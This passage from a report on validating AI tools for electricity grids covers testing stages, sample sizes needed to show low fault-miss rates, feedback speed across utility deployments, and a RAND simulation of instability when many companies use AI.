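None of this advice includes a maximum error rate for entering production. Jones and colleagues tell utilities to set their own thresholds and treat the lack of a decision rule as a red flag. PJM and the California ISO give no figure either. The California ISO says getting a model "80 percent of the way to useful" is the easy part, but that describes effort, not accuracy. The workbook does give one firm number for data, listing records less than 80 percent complete as a red flag.

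The workbook also includes a risk score. Staff rate nine kinds of harm, including injury, loss of service and damage to equipment, from 0 to 5 and add up the ratings. A total of up to 15 counts as low risk, and a total above 30 as high. A tool rated 5 for those three harms and 0 for the rest would score 15 and count as low risk. The workbook's catalogue of AI uses partly makes up for this by grading each use by how serious a failure could be. A utility should go by whichever result shows the higher risk.

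### The stages from past data to withdrawal

The table lists six stages. The measurements and the reasons for sending a tool back are recommendations, drawn partly from the sources above and partly from the failures described in earlier sections. The last column lists what named organisations have done or planned. None of them has published a record of one tool passing through every stage.

| Stage | What staff should measure | What should send the tool back | Documented examples |
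| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test on past data | Error compared with the existing method | No clear improvement | NESO's solar and reserve models, PJM's interchange forecast |
| Replay of known disturbances | Events caught, delay, false alarms | A missed serious event or a late answer | The IEEE committee's classifier, with 81 real events |
| Shadow mode | The same, on live data | Missing inputs, or worse results than in tests | The DFA fault detector at one utility; planned for NESO's reserve model |
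| Advisory use with limits | Misses, overrides, staff time | Staff who ignore the tool or stop checking it | NESO's solar forecast, the California ISO's Genie |
| Production with monitoring | Drift, worst errors, hours out of service | An error above the agreed threshold | NESO's solar forecast; Genie, by its vendor's account |
| Withdrawal | Whether the fallback still works | A corrected version starts again on past data | NESO's replacement of its old wind model |

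Developers can repeat a test on past data overnight. The test should use data from months after the training period and compare the tool's results with a baseline. The California ISO still lacked a baseline when its pilot began, which Jones and colleagues would count as a red flag.

In a replay test, the utility feeds recorded measurements from a past disturbance into the tool in their original order and at their original speed, including any gaps. This can expose failures that don't show up in a yearly average. For example, a tool that forecasts demand in Texas should have to pass a replay of February 2021 using only the weather forecasts available at the time.

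In shadow mode, staff should store each of the tool's answers before they know the outcome, so that nobody can reinterpret it afterwards. This stage exposes practical faults, such as a weather feed that arrives ten minutes late. It would also have shown PJM, before any analyst relied on its bid detector, how often changes in the market data broke the detector.

Advisory use tests the staff as well as the tool. A utility can limit the damage from bad recommendations by starting with one region or capping how far a recommendation may depart from the existing method. For example, it might at first let a reserve model lower the usual reserve by no more than 100 megawatts.

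Staff monitoring a tool in production can easily spot a large change, such as the average fall of 10.4 percent in weekday peak demand in PJM's area between March and May 2020. Walter and colleagues find gradual decline in a model's performance more difficult, because it is unclear when staff should retrain the model or switch to the backup. Alarms help only if someone has time to respond. Jones and colleagues suggest examining three kinds of failure separately: the tool is unavailable, its answer is wrong, or its answer comes too late.

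Approval should apply to one version of a model. According to Khuhro, the panel in Montreal advised against continuously retraining models on the live state of the grid, because control rooms need results they can reproduce and validate. Models still need occasional retraining because of drift, so utilities should at least repeat the replay and the tests on past data for each new version.

Published accounts contain little about who signs off. The California ISO required executive approval before any wider use of Genie. Power Magazine recommends settling approval thresholds, sign-off points and the authority to intervene before deployment. A sensible arrangement would let the development team's manager approve the first two stages, when nothing on the grid depends on the tool. The security team would approve its connection to live data, the head of the control room would approve its advisory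 use, and an executive responsible for reliability would approve its move into production. Withdrawing the tool should need less authority than approving it, so a shift supervisor should be able to return to the fallback at any hour without consulting anyone.

### Why a 1 percent miss rate takes 300 events to show

Suppose a utility will accept a fault detector only if it misses fewer than 1 percent of faults, and in a trial the detector catches all *n* of them. If its true miss rate is *p* and the faults are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

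(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Faults in the trial, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 81 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a tool that detected all 81 of the IEEE committee's real events could therefore still have a miss rate as high as 3.6 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the utility needs a trial of 299 faults with no misses. A trial that allows one miss needs 473 faults, and one that allows two needs 628.

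Good detectors also often fail this test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of catching all 299 faults. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a detector would have to miss fewer than one fault in 5,800. A trial that allows a few misses is fairer, but it needs more faults.

Serious faults are too rare for a utility to collect 300 of them during a pilot. PG&E's review of fires in 2023 and 2024 found 39 that involved high-impedance faults on circuits with fast-trip settings. At that rate, collecting 300 cases would take about 15 years, and the vendor would have changed the software several times by then. Faults that start no fire would add to the total, but only if someone records them. Several utilities could pool their events, though they would first have to show that a detector works equally well on their different circuits.

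The events also have to be independent. The clamp's 2,333 arcs in 21 days are closer to one event than to 2,333 for this calculation, because a detector that recognises one of them will probably recognise nearly all of them.

False alarms are much easier to measure than misses, because quiet periods are plentiful. A detector that checks a new set of readings every four seconds makes 21,600 decisions a day. A few months in shadow mode can therefore give a good estimate of its false-alarm rate but almost no information about its miss rate.

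### What simulated faults can add

A simulator can produce 3,000 faults in an afternoon. If the detector catches them all, its miss rate on simulated faults is probably below 0.1 percent. The utility still needs to know how the detector performs on real faults, which may include types that the simulator leaves out or models incorrectly.

Suppose the simulator is accurate for 95 percent of real faults, and the detector misses 40 percent of the rest. The detector then misses about 2 percent of all real faults, twice the limit, despite its perfect score in simulation. More simulations of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

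The utility could instead test the detector on real faults of the types that the simulator handles badly. If one real fault in 20 is of these types, the detector has to miss fewer than about 18 percent of them to keep the overall miss rate below 1 percent. Fifteen such faults without a miss would be enough to show that, but the utility would have to wait for about 300 real faults to see 15 of them, so the simulations wouldn't shorten the wait.

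Staged faults can shorten a pilot. Once its engineers know which conditions the simulator gets wrong, a utility could drop a live wire onto sand, wet grass and concrete at a test site. Simulation can also help utilities reject tools, since a detector that fails on simple simulated faults is unlikely to do better on a real line.

How much proof a utility needs also depends on what the tool replaces. PG&E's sensors run alongside its relays and inspections, so when a sensor misses a defect, the line is about as safe as it would be without the sensor. If PG&E used the sensors to justify fewer inspections, the same miss could leave the defect undetected. A utility can therefore reasonably add a detector on evidence from 30 events, as long as it keeps its older safeguards until it has more evidence.

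### How soon staff learn that a tool was wrong

The table compares the main deployments, together with PJM's chatbot.

| Tool and task | Consequence of an error | Speed of feedback | Fallback | Published evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NESO's Quartz Solar: solar output in the next hours | Too much or too little reserve | Hours to days | Older forecast | Error figures, mostly from past data |
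| NESO's Dynamic Reserve Setting: reserve for the next day | Shortage in an extreme half-hour | A day for each half-hour, many months for the shortage rate | Previous reserve method | Tests on past data |
| ERCOT's forecasts of batteries and large customers | Poor preparation for the evening peak | Minutes to a week | Not described | No error figures |
| PG&E's DFA and EFD: failing parts | Wasted trips, or a missed defect that starts a fire | Days to years | Inspections and relays | Counts of successes |
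| PG&E's downed conductor detection: cutting power to fallen wires | Needless outage, or a live wire on the ground | Hours for false trips; misses often emerge only after a fire | Ordinary relays | Outage counts and PG&E's analysis of causes |
| California ISO's Genie: outage review | A conflict reaches later checks or the control room | Minutes for a wrong flag; a miss may never emerge | Manual review | Speed, but no error rate |
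| PJM's chatbot: rules and manuals | Staff apply the wrong rule | Whenever someone checks the document | Asking an expert | A general judgement by PJM |

Forecasting tools are the easiest of these to approve. A half-hourly forecast can be scored 48 times a day, or 17,520 times a year. Errors in neighbouring half-hours tend to be similar, so these scores are less informative than the same number of independent ones, but a few months can still give a useful comparison. The old and new forecasts can run on the same days, so difficult weather affects both. Most errors do limited harm because reserve capacity covers them.

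This may help explain why forecasting is ahead of other uses. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute that took part in the CIGRE work, sees tangible benefits, particularly in forecasting demand and renewable output, but considers the field as a whole to be at an early stage. ERCOT describes machine learning as proven to improve real-time decisions, though it gives no error figures.

Fast feedback doesn't show how a forecast will perform in extreme conditions. A winter storm like the one in Texas may come once in a decade, so the utility has as little evidence about such storms as about rare faults. The utility can approve the forecast for ordinary days and require staff to compare it with a second method when the weather is outside the range of the training data.

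A utility gets quick feedback only on the alerts a detector raises. To find out what the detector missed, the utility has to pay for extra checks, such as inspecting a random sample of poles that produced no alerts.

Open-ended assistants are the hardest to approve, because somebody has to grade each answer. If an expert needs ten minutes per answer, grading 300 takes 50 hours. The results apply only to the kinds of question in the sample, and staff will soon ask other kinds.

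An assistant is easier to evaluate if a utility approves it for one narrow task at a time. When a tool only marks outage requests as complete or incomplete, staff can count how many it marks correctly. The California ISO could therefore set a pass mark for Genie's flags long before it could set one for Genie's answers to any question a reviewer might type.

### Effects that separate approvals can miss

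Each of these tests examines one tool at one organisation, but tools that pass individually could still cause trouble together. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explored this possibility in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), using a simple model adapted from an existing game-theory model of an electricity system. The model's "operators" are generating companies, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much demand to serve, rather than grid operators.

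Each company tries to maximise its own payoff, and all of them lose heavily when supply and demand do not match. At every step, the program picks one company at random and lets it change its choice, unless a simulated communication failure has cut it off. The company usually picks an option with a high payoff but occasionally picks a bad one. Overall performance equals the benefits of consumption minus the costs of generation and the penalty for any mismatch.

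The researchers gave some companies one AI advantage at a time: considering every possible action while the others considered only small changes, acting more often, having half as many communication failures, or choosing the best option more reliably. For each advantage, they gradually increased the number of AI users from one company of each type to about twelve. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

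Only the wider choice of actions made the system unstable. With one or three AI users of each type, performance rose and stayed high. With six or more of each, it rose faster, but a growing number of runs then dropped towards a much worse state. A company that can choose any action can occasionally make a very large mistake. Companies limited to small changes can't compensate for it, and another AI user may make it worse. When the researchers limited the AI users to small changes too, the system became stable again.

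The result depends on the assumption that AI users consider drastic actions and sometimes choose bad ones, while people never make large changes. The same collapse occurred when Tapia and colleagues reproduced the original model, which has no AI but lets every company consider every action, so the cause is the range of choices, whoever makes them. The model has no central authority to coordinate the companies the way a grid operator does, and it can't represent an overloaded line or a cascading failure. The researchers could not fully reproduce the original model's results, and RAND published the work as a working paper to invite informal peer review.

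RAND has also described the study to a general audience as thousands of simulations of "a working power grid", which makes the model sound more realistic than it is. The experiment shows how a group of tools can cause harm even though the first few caused none, but it does not show that the real grid would get worse as more companies adopt AI.

Shared forecasts could produce a similar effect more simply. Suppose ten companies each use a forecast whose errors have a standard deviation of 50 megawatts. The standard deviation of the total error is about 158 megawatts if the errors are independent, but 500 megawatts if all ten companies buy the same forecast and make the same errors. Each company's acceptance test would show 50 megawatts in both cases, so only someone who knew which forecast every company used could see the difference.

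RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report their use of AI, which could reveal such overlaps if the reports name the vendor and model. It also recommends "sandboxes", where companies can test tools before connecting them to the grid. A sandbox would have to run many companies' tools at once to catch the effects in Tapia and colleagues' model. A grid operator could also limit how much an automated tool may change a plant's output or a customer's demand in one step, to give the rest of the system time to compensate for a mistake.
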